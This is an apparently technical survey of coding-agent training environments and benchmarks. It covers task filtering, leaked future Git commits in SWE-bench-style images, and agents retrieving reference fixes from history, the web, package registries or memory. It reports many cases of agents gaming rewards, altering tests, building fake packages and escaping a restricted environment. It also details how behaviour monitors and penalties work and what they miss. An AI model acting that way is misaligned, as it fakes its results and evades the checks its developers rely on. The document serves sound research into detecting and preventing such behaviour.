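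The Reflection Team withheld the reference fix from the stricter review so that the reviewer would have only the information the agent has. The effect of this choice may depend on the judge. When Aggarwal and Hu gave their two judges the fix, 5 of 138 verdicts changed, but 6 changed when they reran the original prompt.

In the stricter review, a model answers each of three questions three times, and a single negative answer rejects the task. Like OpenAI's rule for its annotators, this can discard many good tasks. If each of the nine answers were independently wrong 5% of the time, 37% of good tasks would be rejected. The real loss would be smaller because answers from one model tend to agree. The Reflection Team reports no error rates for the judges of its software tasks.

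### Filtering by solve rate

Developers can also screen tasks by *solve rate*, the share of a model's attempts that pass. This needs no judgement about the issue or the tests, and a very low rate often indicates a fault in the task. The Qwen Team had an early version of one of its models attempt tasks from SWE-rebench several times each. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, while the tasks it often solved were mostly good.

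Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. Even among tasks of similar difficulty, agents solved flagged tasks less often than unflagged ones, by more than 50 percentage points. The judges may have mislabeled some hard tasks as unfair, but that can't explain the whole pattern.

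For OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues had the model GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times and kept successful attempts only from tasks that it solved once or twice. What this filter removes depends on the model's true chance of solving a task:

| Chance of success per attempt | Dropped as never solved | Kept | Dropped as too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |
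| 10% | 66% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 24% | 68% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The filter can also remove fair tasks that are hard, as the second row shows. If the model solves a fair task once in 20 attempts on average, it will usually fail all four attempts, and the filter will treat the task like one that no patch can pass. Suppose a collection of 1,000 tasks contains 300 broken ones and 200 fair ones of this difficulty. Dropping every unsolved task removes all 300 broken tasks and about 163 of the hard ones.

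A judge could do better. On tasks not used to design their prompt, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 89% of those that human audits had found overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine. At these rates, they would remove 267 of the 300 broken tasks and only 8 of the 200 hard ones. They would probably remove more of the hard tasks than that, because at least 90% of leading agents had solved each of the "fine" tasks in the test. It is unknown how often the judges reject fair tasks that agents find hard, which are the tasks a filter most needs to keep.

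Solve rates also do little to identify tests that accept wrong patches. Such tests raise the solve rate, which can move a faulty task into the range the filter keeps. A solve rate applies only to the model that made the attempts, so developers have to repeat the filtering as their models improve.

It is safer to use solve rates to decide which tasks to inspect. During Beam's training, *task-health judges* examined groups in which every attempt had failed to determine whether the cause was real difficulty, an unclear issue, a broken environment or a grading error. For command-line tasks, the Reflection Team simply discarded those that a strong model repeatedly failed, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task is faulty.

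### Does the screening improve training?

The Qwen Team trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without its quality filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and *SWE-Bench Pro* and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team does not say how many runs each result is based on. It credits more reliable rewards, but the gains might also come from the filter removing many tasks that the model never solves, which would help even if every reward had been correct because the model spends fewer attempts on such tasks.

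*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports a larger effect in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used ExLabel to filter 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at the remaining tasks. The model reached 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified, more than 11 points above the same model trained on the unfiltered tasks.

Other developers have not isolated the effect. Fu and colleagues say their difficulty filter makes training more efficient, but they compare OpenSWE only with another dataset, not with an unfiltered version of OpenSWE. Badertdinov and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

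Filtering also leaves less data to train on, and the gain in quality may not make up for the loss. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team had a model score attempts at writing whole repositories and fine-tuned another model on the best 9,139. The trained model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size. Training on all 19,050 attempts raised the score to 24.8 but took more computing.

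### Shared blind spots and a fair test

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it selects tasks for. The Qwen Team's judge and the model the team trained are both Qwen models. If both have memorized that Django calls its new option `edit_only`, the judge may rate the issue as clear, and training then rewards the other model for recalling the name. If neither model checks "3h" on the duration library, the judge accepts a weak test, and the trained model can earn the reward with a patch that fixes only "2h".

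More votes from the same model won't remove an error it makes every time, but adding a second model can help. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the valid tasks, but only 4% were flagged by both it and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, since they were probably all trained on Django's code.

The choice of judge also determines which tasks are removed. Wang and colleagues compared their own checker, PAIChecker, with SPICE on 644 tasks. SPICE flagged 143 tasks and PAIChecker flagged 281, but only 78 were flagged by both. If the two had flagged tasks independently, the overlap would have been about 62. The checkers look for partly different faults, so neither list is necessarily wrong, but passing one is weak evidence that a task would pass the other.

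A fair test of a judge would use a random sample of the tasks that developers train models on, including those that models always or never solve. People who know the projects would label the tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge would come from a different model family than the model being trained. The researchers would report the share of faulty tasks caught and the share of good tasks wrongly rejected, separately for easy and hard tasks.

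They would also have to check the judge's reasons, because a judge can reject a faulty task for a fault the task doesn't have. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a benchmark of such judges, on which counting every flagged task as a detected fault can overstate the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

The test would then need to compare the same model trained on three sets of tasks: the judge's selection, a random selection of the same size, and another random selection of that size with the same mix of solve rates as the judge's. Each training run would be repeated several times. Only an advantage over the matched selection would show that the judge improves the rewards and doesn't just pick tasks of convenient difficulty. The training experiment by Liu and colleagues came close to this, but it compared the judge's selection with a set made up mainly of rejected tasks,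 and a random selection would be a more realistic alternative.

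## Future commits left in the repository's history

Even a task with a clear issue and sound tests gives a misleading reward if the agent can find the maintainers' fix in its own copy of the repository. This happened in SWE-bench and in several benchmarks modelled on it. The cause is how Git, the program that records these projects' history, stores old versions.

### Why going back leaves later commits in place

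A Git commit contains the saved files, a message, a date and the identifiers of its *parents*, the commits it builds on. Git computes each identifier, a long string called a *hash*, from the commit's contents. A commit links only to earlier commits, because later ones don't exist yet when Git creates it. Git keeps all the commits in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project.

Git also stores *references*, which are names that point to commits. A *branch* is a name that moves forward as programmers add commits, and a *tag* usually marks a release. Suppose the duration library has four commits:

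```
c1 <------ c2 <------ c3 <------ c4
           |          |          |
         base       fix for    branch "main",
         commit      "2h"      tag "v1.4"
```

To prepare the task, a developer downloads the whole repository and *checks out* c2. Git changes the visible files to their c2 versions, but c3 and c4 stay in the `.git` folder. The ordinary log lists only c2 and c1, because it follows parent links back from c2, so the environment looks clean. But `main` and `v1.4` still point to c4, whose parent is c3. An agent that looks at the history behind every reference will find the fix, with its message and every changed line.

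Deleting only `main` doesn't help, because `v1.4` leads to the same commits. Deleting both makes c3 and c4 *unreachable*, meaning no reference leads to them. Git still normally keeps unreachable commits for at least two weeks, in case someone deleted a reference by mistake, and anyone with the hash can open them. The *reflog*, a local record of where references used to point, can preserve them for longer.

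SWE-bench's software downloaded each project from a mirror, a copy that the team keeps with its full history, and moved the download back to the base commit. It then removed the *remote*, the stored address of the mirror, so an agent couldn't use it to download more. But the later commits were already on the machine, and an agent could still reach them through the tags of later releases.

### The 2025 report and what followed

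In September 2025, a researcher at Meta reported to the SWE-bench project that agents were reading later commits during evaluation. One agent, while fixing a bug in pytest 5.2.4, found that a later version already contained the fix and decided to apply the same change.

Members of the SWE-bench team called the leak an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide later history and thought it was enough. They prepared new images without the later commits and maintained that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs and did not change the overall trends. That may well be right, but they had little evidence for it, because they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs.

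The team had read many transcripts without noticing the problem. One member explained that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, and suggested that these models might have learned to do so from reward hacking in training.

Two months later, SWE-bench (2025) published a comparison of all submitted patches with the reference fixes. On average, 6.7% of a submission's patches for SWE-bench Verified contained the exact reference fix, ignoring comments. The highest rate was 13%, except for one submission at 78.7%, apparently because the wrong file was uploaded. The team now plans to ask for an explanation whenever a submission's rate exceeds 20%.

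This check can catch an agent that copies most of its answers, but it is poor at detecting occasional copying. An agent that copied one fix in 20 would stay well below the threshold, and one that reworded what it copied would not match at all. A match doesn't prove copying either, since many short fixes have one natural form and a model may remember others from its training data.

Other benchmarks had the same fault. Someone reported it in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, and it was still causing problems in May 2026, when engineers at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, investigated it. They also found it in Multi-SWE-bench (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but the code for building them still had the fault, so rebuilding them would bring back the leak. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other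 branches but kept tags that could lead to the fix.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak in SWE-bench Multilingual to image-building code that removed later commits only for Python projects. For projects in other languages, the code only removed the Git remote, as the original SWE-bench had done. Some task descriptions also included the pull request number, which an agent could use to find the right commit.

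### A training run that improved too fast

Poolside found the leak while training its model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning. One Monday, its engineers saw that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen by 20% over the weekend, to about 64%. The earlier score was about 44% if the 20% meant percentage points, or about 53% if it meant a relative increase. The new score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

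The engineers suspected reward hacking because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They traced the jump to unpruned repository history in the task images. In a task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the agent searched the history for a function name, found the commit with the fix and displayed the full commit. In its comments, the agent described this as a search for a "reference implementation".

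Poolside removed the history outside the current branch and sent corrections to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. Adams and colleagues give no score for the repaired images, so it is unclear how much of the 64% came from copied fixes. When they reviewed more attempts, they found the agent looking for fixes elsewhere, including on the web.

The engineers measured progress on SWE-Bench Pro and do not say whether the images for the training tasks also contained future commits. If those images were clean, reinforcement learning may simply have made the agent explore more, which happened to lead it to the answers on SWE-Bench Pro. If the training images also leaked answers, the reward would have directly reinforced copying.

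Group-relative training reinforces copying most strongly on tasks the model cannot solve without it, because an attempt that copies the fix may be the only one in its group to pass. Copying can spread even if it is rare at first. If 1% of attempts looked at later commits in a run the size of DeepSWE's, each step would include about five such attempts, and each success would make later ones more likely.

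A leak also makes faulty tasks harder to detect. The pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` rejects almost every independent solution but accepts a copy of the reference fix. If an agent copies the fix in one attempt out of four, a filter based on solve rates will keep the task because it appears difficult but solvable. Training on such a task may then reward only the attempts that copied the fix.

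### How much scores fall after cleaning

Zheng and colleagues compared eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later commits. All the models used the same agent program, OpenClaw, and had no access to the wider internet. After the removal, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 points, and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

Each model had only one run in each condition, so a change of 2 points could easily be due to chance. But none of the eight models scored higher after cleaning. If cleaning made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this result would occur less than 1% of the time.

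A larger comparison, by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, used the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers, who work at Amazon, ran each model on the public images and on cleaned ones in which the visible files were identical. They also counted how often an agent opened the exact commit containing the reference fix and then passed the task:

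| Model | Public images | Cleaned images | Change in points | Opened the fix and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | −0.88 | 0.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 | 4.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | −0.05 | 0.90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | −0.57 | 0.00% |
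| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 | 0.21% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the small changes are probably noise, but the large ones are enough to change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6 scores almost 3 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public images, but about 3 points lower on the cleaned images.

The last column is a minimum because it leaves out agents that saw the fix in a list of changes, in a copy on another branch or through a later commit that revealed what it did. This may be why Opus 4.6 lost more points than the column accounts for. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than the column accounts for, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

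In each of the three families with two models in the table, the newer model opened the fix far more often. This fits the suspicion that models learn to do this in training, but newer models may just investigate a repository more thoroughly.

Gupta and colleagues then tested four Qwen models with an added instruction to inspect the history before editing any file. It told them to search the whole history, including commits outside the current branch:

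| Model | Cleaned images | Public images | Public images, told to inspect history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.39% | 57.75% | 64.51% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.68% | 51.40% | 66.81% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.68% | 47.44% | 55.51% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.22% | 46.70% | 48.91% |

Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell by 14.4 points when future commits were removed from the public images, even though nobody had told it to look at the history. About a quarter of its successes on the original images therefore depended on the leak. Its developers had published a score of 44.3%, close to its result on the cleaned images. They may have used clean images, or their agent program may have made the model less likely to look at the history.

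With the instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.1 points higher than on the cleaned images. The leak is the most likely explanation for most of this gain, since the researchers attribute 23.1 percentage points of the model's score to leaked history. Some of the gain may instead come from reading *earlier* history, which can legitimately help an agent. No run in the comparison combined the instruction with cleaned images, so this can't be ruled out.

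These results also show that a model that ignores the history under ordinary instructions can exploit it heavily when a few sentences in the prompt point to it. Rewards could do the same, so a low effect measured before training may not stay low.

### Isn't reading the history what programmers do?

When the SWE-bench leak became public, some programmers objected that it is sensible for an agent to check whether someone has already fixed a bug. They have a point, since a fix may exist on a development branch, and maintainers routinely copy such fixes into older releases. Programmers also read old commits to find out when a bug appeared and why the code was written as it was.

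The programmer who wrote the original fix could read every commit up to the base commit, but the fix did not exist yet. Nor does a fix exist when a company uses a coding agent on a new bug. An agent trained to look for a future commit will find none, and it will have had less practice at working out the solution.

Earlier commits can also contain most of an answer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe an agent working on bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug report, an old problem had returned. The agent looked up the commit that had fixed the old problem, which apparently predated the base commit, and followed it almost line for line.

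Le and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to investigate a returning bug, but they still class it as leakage because the workspace contained the answer. That classification is defensible for a benchmark that measures whether a model can devise a fix by itself. It seems too strict for training, because the original programmer could have read the same commit and users would want an agent to find it.

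Telling the two kinds of history apart is harder for someone who has only a transcript of the attempt. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, wrote rules for this when they checked a small coding agent trained at Microsoft Research. A language model applies the rules to suspicious transcripts:

| Evidence in the transcript | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The commit has an earlier date than the base commit | Past; the strongest single sign |
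| The agent asked for a file as it was just before a certain commit | Past; it was recovering older code |
| The commit appears in the ordinary log | Past; this log lists only the base commit and what led to it |
| The message cites a lower issue number than the task's | Probably past, but weak evidence |
| The commit is later than the base commit, cites the same issue and changes the same files as the reference fix | Future; a genuine leak |

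Issue numbers are weak evidence of which change came first because projects may use more than one numbering system. SWE-bench names its Django tasks after GitHub pull requests, such as 14311, while Django's commit messages cite tickets from a separate tracker, such as 32314. A ticket with a higher number can be years older than the pull request.

Dates can also be misleading. A programmer may write a fix on a separate branch, and other people may add commits to the main branch before the fix is merged. If the base commit is one of those, the fix can have an earlier date than the base commit even though it was merged later. The exact test is whether a commit is an *ancestor* of the base commit, meaning it can be reached from the base commit by following parent links backwards. This check can be automated but requires the repository, so a judge that sees only the transcript often can't do it.

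The rules matter because most suspicious behaviour is innocent. A simple pattern search flagged 546 of 2,499 FrogNano runs for possible reward hacking of any kind, and the judge confirmed only 31. Ordinary debugging with Git caused many of the false alarms. Penalising agents whenever they read the history would mainly discourage a useful skill.

Kim and colleagues state that their safeguards blocked every attempt, but an appendix describes one Django run as an effective hack, and that run earned the reward.

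### Removing the future and keeping the past

It is safer to remove the later commits than to judge afterwards whether an agent used them. An environment is clean if every commit in its `.git` folder is either the base commit or one of its ancestors. The common repairs meet this condition in different ways:

| Repair | Later commits | Earlier history | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the remote | Remain | Remains | Tags and other references still lead to the fix |
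| Delete later references, then prune | Git erases them | Remains | One forgotten tag or reflog entry keeps them |
| Make a shallow copy of the base commit | Never arrive | Mostly missing | An agent with network access may download the rest |
| Start a new repository with one commit | Disappear with the old `.git` folder | Missing | The agent cannot trace when a bug appeared |

Pruning matches real work best because the agent keeps the history that the original programmer had. Gupta and colleagues deleted all remotes and references and created a single new branch at the base commit. Deleting references leaves the future commits in the repository, so Git must also clear the reflog and erase the unreachable commits without the usual waiting period.

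Deleting every tag can break a build or change a test result, because some Python projects calculate their version number from the latest tag. A pruning script can avoid this by keeping the tags that point to ancestors of the base commit. Pruning each task separately also uses more storage, because tasks from the same project can no longer share one copy of the history.

A *shallow copy* contains only the most recent commits up to a chosen point. That point must be the base commit, because a shallow copy of the project's newest version would contain the fixed code. Git follows links between commits only backwards, so a shallow copy that starts at the base commit excludes later commits. However, it also omits most of the earlier history, and if it still has the remote's address, an agent with network access can request the missing history.

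Replacing the repository's history with a single commit is the simplest repair to get right. Le and colleagues do this by deleting the old history and creating a new repository from the files at the buggy commit. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses the same method and restores the original history only for scoring. But the agent then gets no practice at using history to understand a bug, and it can't look up an earlier fix like the one in bluemonday.

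Whichever repair they choose, developers should check the finished image, since SWE-bench's first attempt to hide later history failed without anyone noticing. They can check that every stored commit is an ancestor of the base commit, which a script can do for hundreds of thousands of environments without a language model. Testing only whether Git can still open the reference fix by its hash is too weak, because maintainers often copy a fix to older release branches, where it gets a different hash.

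Cleaning the `.git` folder does not remove copies of the fix elsewhere. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026) still found agents reading the original project's history and applying the human fix verbatim in SWE-bench Verified runs with recent models. The agents could have got the history from an outdated image or over the network, where the projects' full histories remain public.

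## Other routes to the known fix, and penalising them in training

Pruning removes the fix from the agent's copy of the repository, but the fix is still public. The maintainers of the duration library merged it on GitHub and released it in version 1.4, which anyone can install from a *package registry*, an online service that distributes published packages. An agent with a network connection can read the corrected function in either place. If version 1.4 was in the model's training data, the agent may be able to reproduce the fix without a connection.

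Poolside's agent tried other routes to the known fix after engineers pruned the repository's history. Adams and colleagues found it looking for the original project on GitHub. Even with GitHub blocked, agents tried package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site, though not always successfully.

### Later releases, web pages and leftover files

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives examples from well-known Python projects. On a pytest task, the agent installed a newer release and read the corrected code there. On an Astropy task, it downloaded the current version of the faulty file, and on a Django task it read the change history of the original ticket.

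Other copies of the fix may already be on the machine. Developers usually run the tests with the reference fix before they accept a task, which can leave compiled files, logs or caches that contain the answer. Xiaomi's developers removed these, then had a separate "hack agent" search each environment for remaining leaks. It found many routes to the fix that their clean-up had missed and that they had not seen in training. They repeated the clean-up and search until the agent found no more.

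An agent can also work out that a fix exists. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix.

### Cursor's audit

The jq case comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which describes an audit Cursor carried out in June 2026. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without being told which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits, which Cursor's older images still contained. Of the attempts that passed, 63% retrieved the fix.

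Cursor then ran the benchmarks again in a sealed environment. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked all network traffic except to approved package registries:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
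| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, and the article recommends Cursor's own private benchmark as an alternative. However, Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the audit does not make Cursor's product look good.

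The scores fell by much less than the amount of copying would suggest. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1%, Opus passed about 55% of all tasks using a retrieved fix, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. One frontier model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them without access to GitHub.

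Copying the known fix is a problem in training even when the model could have solved the task itself. The reward then reinforces searching for the fix instead of debugging the code.

Jain concludes that newer models copy far more than older ones, although GPT models do not show the same increase. Later results are mixed. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs (5%). TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that cheating rates measured by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to double figures for models from several other companies.

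### Conflicting results for Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than 1 point in Cursor's sealed environment, but Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of 6.87 points when they removed only the later commits. Chance could explain part of the difference, since each of the scores they compared has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

Different prompts are a more likely cause. Jain mentions that models tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. In the runs by Gupta and colleagues, Opus 4.6 opened the commit containing the fix on only 4.67% of tasks, or about 34 of 731, so an agent program or prompt that made it search the history slightly less often could have removed much of the effect.

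Cursor's sealed environment also left package registries open, so Opus may have found the fix there instead. Nobody has yet run the model with each set of prompts in each kind of environment, which would show how much the prompts and the environment each contribute.

### What models remember

Blocking the network does not stop a model from reproducing a fix it saw in its training data. OpenAI tested for such contamination in February 2026 by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit any details the other model had memorised, changing its approach after each reply.

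A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, in which all three models reproduced specific details:

- GPT-5.2 saw part of the description of a Django task. It named the right class and method and gave the exact condition that the fix had added.
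- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted the code that the fix had removed, including a comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of another Django task. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new rule for valid usernames.

The probe shows that models can recall this information, but not how often they use it, because GPT-5 had the answers and pressed the models for them. OpenAI also does not report the share of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination. Exact copies seem to be uncommon, since SWE-bench found the complete reference fix in an average of 6.7% of each submission's patches. But that comparison would miss any case where a model remembers only a name or the general approach and writes the rest itself.

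Remembering the known fix helps a model most when the issue is incomplete. If the issue and the code make clear what to do, a capable model can work out the fix, and memory only saves effort. But if the tests require a detail that the issue leaves out, such as the parameter name `edit_only` in Django task 14725, memory may be the only reliable way to pass. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task referred to the Django version that introduced the parameter.

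The probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference fix.

### Qwen's behaviour monitor

In training the model described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team first tried to block access to the fix by removing remotes, branches and tags from the repositories. Later in training, agents began trying to reconnect to GitHub or download the history by other means. The team improved its blocker, inspected attempts by hand and reported that it had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

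*The Verification Horizon*, published three months later, treats such blocking as necessary but insufficient, because agents keep finding new routes. The Qwen Team reviewed training attempts by another model, Qwen-Turbo, which passed 60.0% of the time overall. Seven kinds of suspicious behaviour had different pass rates:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading or applying a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
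| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing decisions on how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Writing code to suit the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team had removed later commits from these environments, which probably explains why searching the history did not help. Only the two behaviours that bring in the fix from elsewhere had above-average pass rates, so a reward based on tests alone would tend to reinforce them. But the association is weak, and agents may have looked up solutions mainly for certain kinds of task.

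The *behaviour monitor* logs the agent's commands, network accesses and Git operations, the files it opened and edited, and the patch it submitted. It compares this log with a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that displays the merged changes. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, how the behaviour could leak the fix, and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor applies a token-level penalty, which reduces the reward for that behaviour even if the patch passes every test.

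The team updates the patterns throughout training. After each interval, it samples recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in these attempts. The team adds recurring ones to the list of patterns and uses the updated list in the next round.

The Qwen Team does not give a formula for its penalty, but Xiaomi's method is easy to follow. If a grading agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, Xiaomi sets its reward to zero before comparing it with the rest of the group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, one with its own fix and one with a copied fix. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's average, the correction has this effect:

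| Reward | Own fix | Copied fix | Each of the six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Copied fix set to zero | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

If the copied fix were the only pass, all eight rewards would become zero. Training would no longer reinforce copying on that task, but it would not discourage it either. To discourage copying, the copied fix would have to receive a lower reward than an honest failure.

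According to *MiMo-V2.6*, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. The developers had also isolated the environments from the network, so the low rate is not due to the penalty alone.

### How much the monitor improved

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three benchmarks. A *flagged pass* is an attempt that passes the tests and triggers the monitor, and a *clean pass* is one that passes without triggering it. Adding the two gives the ordinary pass rate:

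| Benchmark | Flagged passes: without → with monitor | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitor lowered the model's average score by 7.7 points when only test results counted. Without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high during training while clean passes fell sharply towards the end.

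The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates how much better the monitored model became at programming. The calculation counts every flagged pass as a failure, although the unmonitored model could probably have solved many of those tasks by itself. If it could have solved two thirds of them, roughly the proportion Dan and colleagues found for another model, its unaided score would have been about 59%, close to the monitored model's 60.5%. The monitor may therefore have mainly changed how the model reached its solutions. That change is still valuable because users' new bugs have no published fix to copy.

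"Clean" also means only that the monitor found nothing. The agent may still have obtained the fix by a route missing from the list, or from memory, which leaves no trace in a log of commands and files. Training makes this worse because it penalises the listed routes and continues to reward any others that work. The results come from the same monitor, so whatever it misses affects both the training and the measurement. A more convincing comparison would test both models in sealed environments and have a separate auditor read the attempts.

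Monitors can also raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that most of the attempts flagged by simple rules were innocent, so a monitor needs a second check before it penalises a match.

### What each defence costs

Cutting off the network gives the strongest protection against web retrieval. Dan and colleagues let the agent reach only the model that runs it, then restore the full connection for grading. This avoids a problem Poolside had when it blocked GitHub, which its set-up and grading software also needed.

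Working offline is unrealistic, though, since programmers routinely install packages and read documentation. Some agents that could not download a package created a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the agents' own environments but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to clean copies. Isolation can also fail. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, describe OpenAI models that escaped a restricted environment while searching for answers to a security test.

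Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared network restrictions with a simple instruction to solve the task independently. They ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing future commits, and had the same three models judge each attempt by majority vote. The table gives the range across the three models tested:

| Network | Instruction to work independently | Attempts that tried a shortcut | Passes helped by a shortcut, as a share of all attempts | Pass rate |
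|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | 61–90% | 36–72% | 81–90% |
| Off | No | 59–91% | 15–26% | 71–77% |
| On | Yes | 10–14% | 3–6% | 73–77% |
| Off | Yes | 9–14% | 3–7% | 73–79% |

Turning off the network made shortcuts less successful but barely reduced the number of attempts. Most of the shortcuts that still worked offline probably came from memory, because the judges also counted code reconstructed from training data as a shortcut. The instruction reduced both attempts and successes, and it left the agent free to use the network for legitimate work. However, the judges can recognise the use of memory only from what an agent writes, so some models may have kept relying on memory without saying so. People agreed with the judges on 82% of decisions about whether a shortcut had succeeded.

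An instruction not to copy the known fix works only if the model follows it. When Poolside added one to its prompts, copying decreased measurably but did not stop. Adams and colleagues argue that a clear rule is still useful because it makes it fair to penalise copying. In training, however, the agent might learn to avoid copying only when the prompt forbids it.

An allow-list preserves more of an agent's normal working conditions than blocking all network access. Cursor's list permits package registries, so agents can still install what a project needs. But those registries may also contain later releases of the project that include the fix. A registry copy that hides everything published after the base commit would prevent this, but a suitable copy would have to be maintained for each task.

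Penalties allow the most realistic conditions, because the agent keeps its web access and is judged on how it uses it. But developers then need a monitor that can tell research from copying. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that found code for a similar, simpler problem on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Programmers do this all the time, but a rule against outside code would penalise it.

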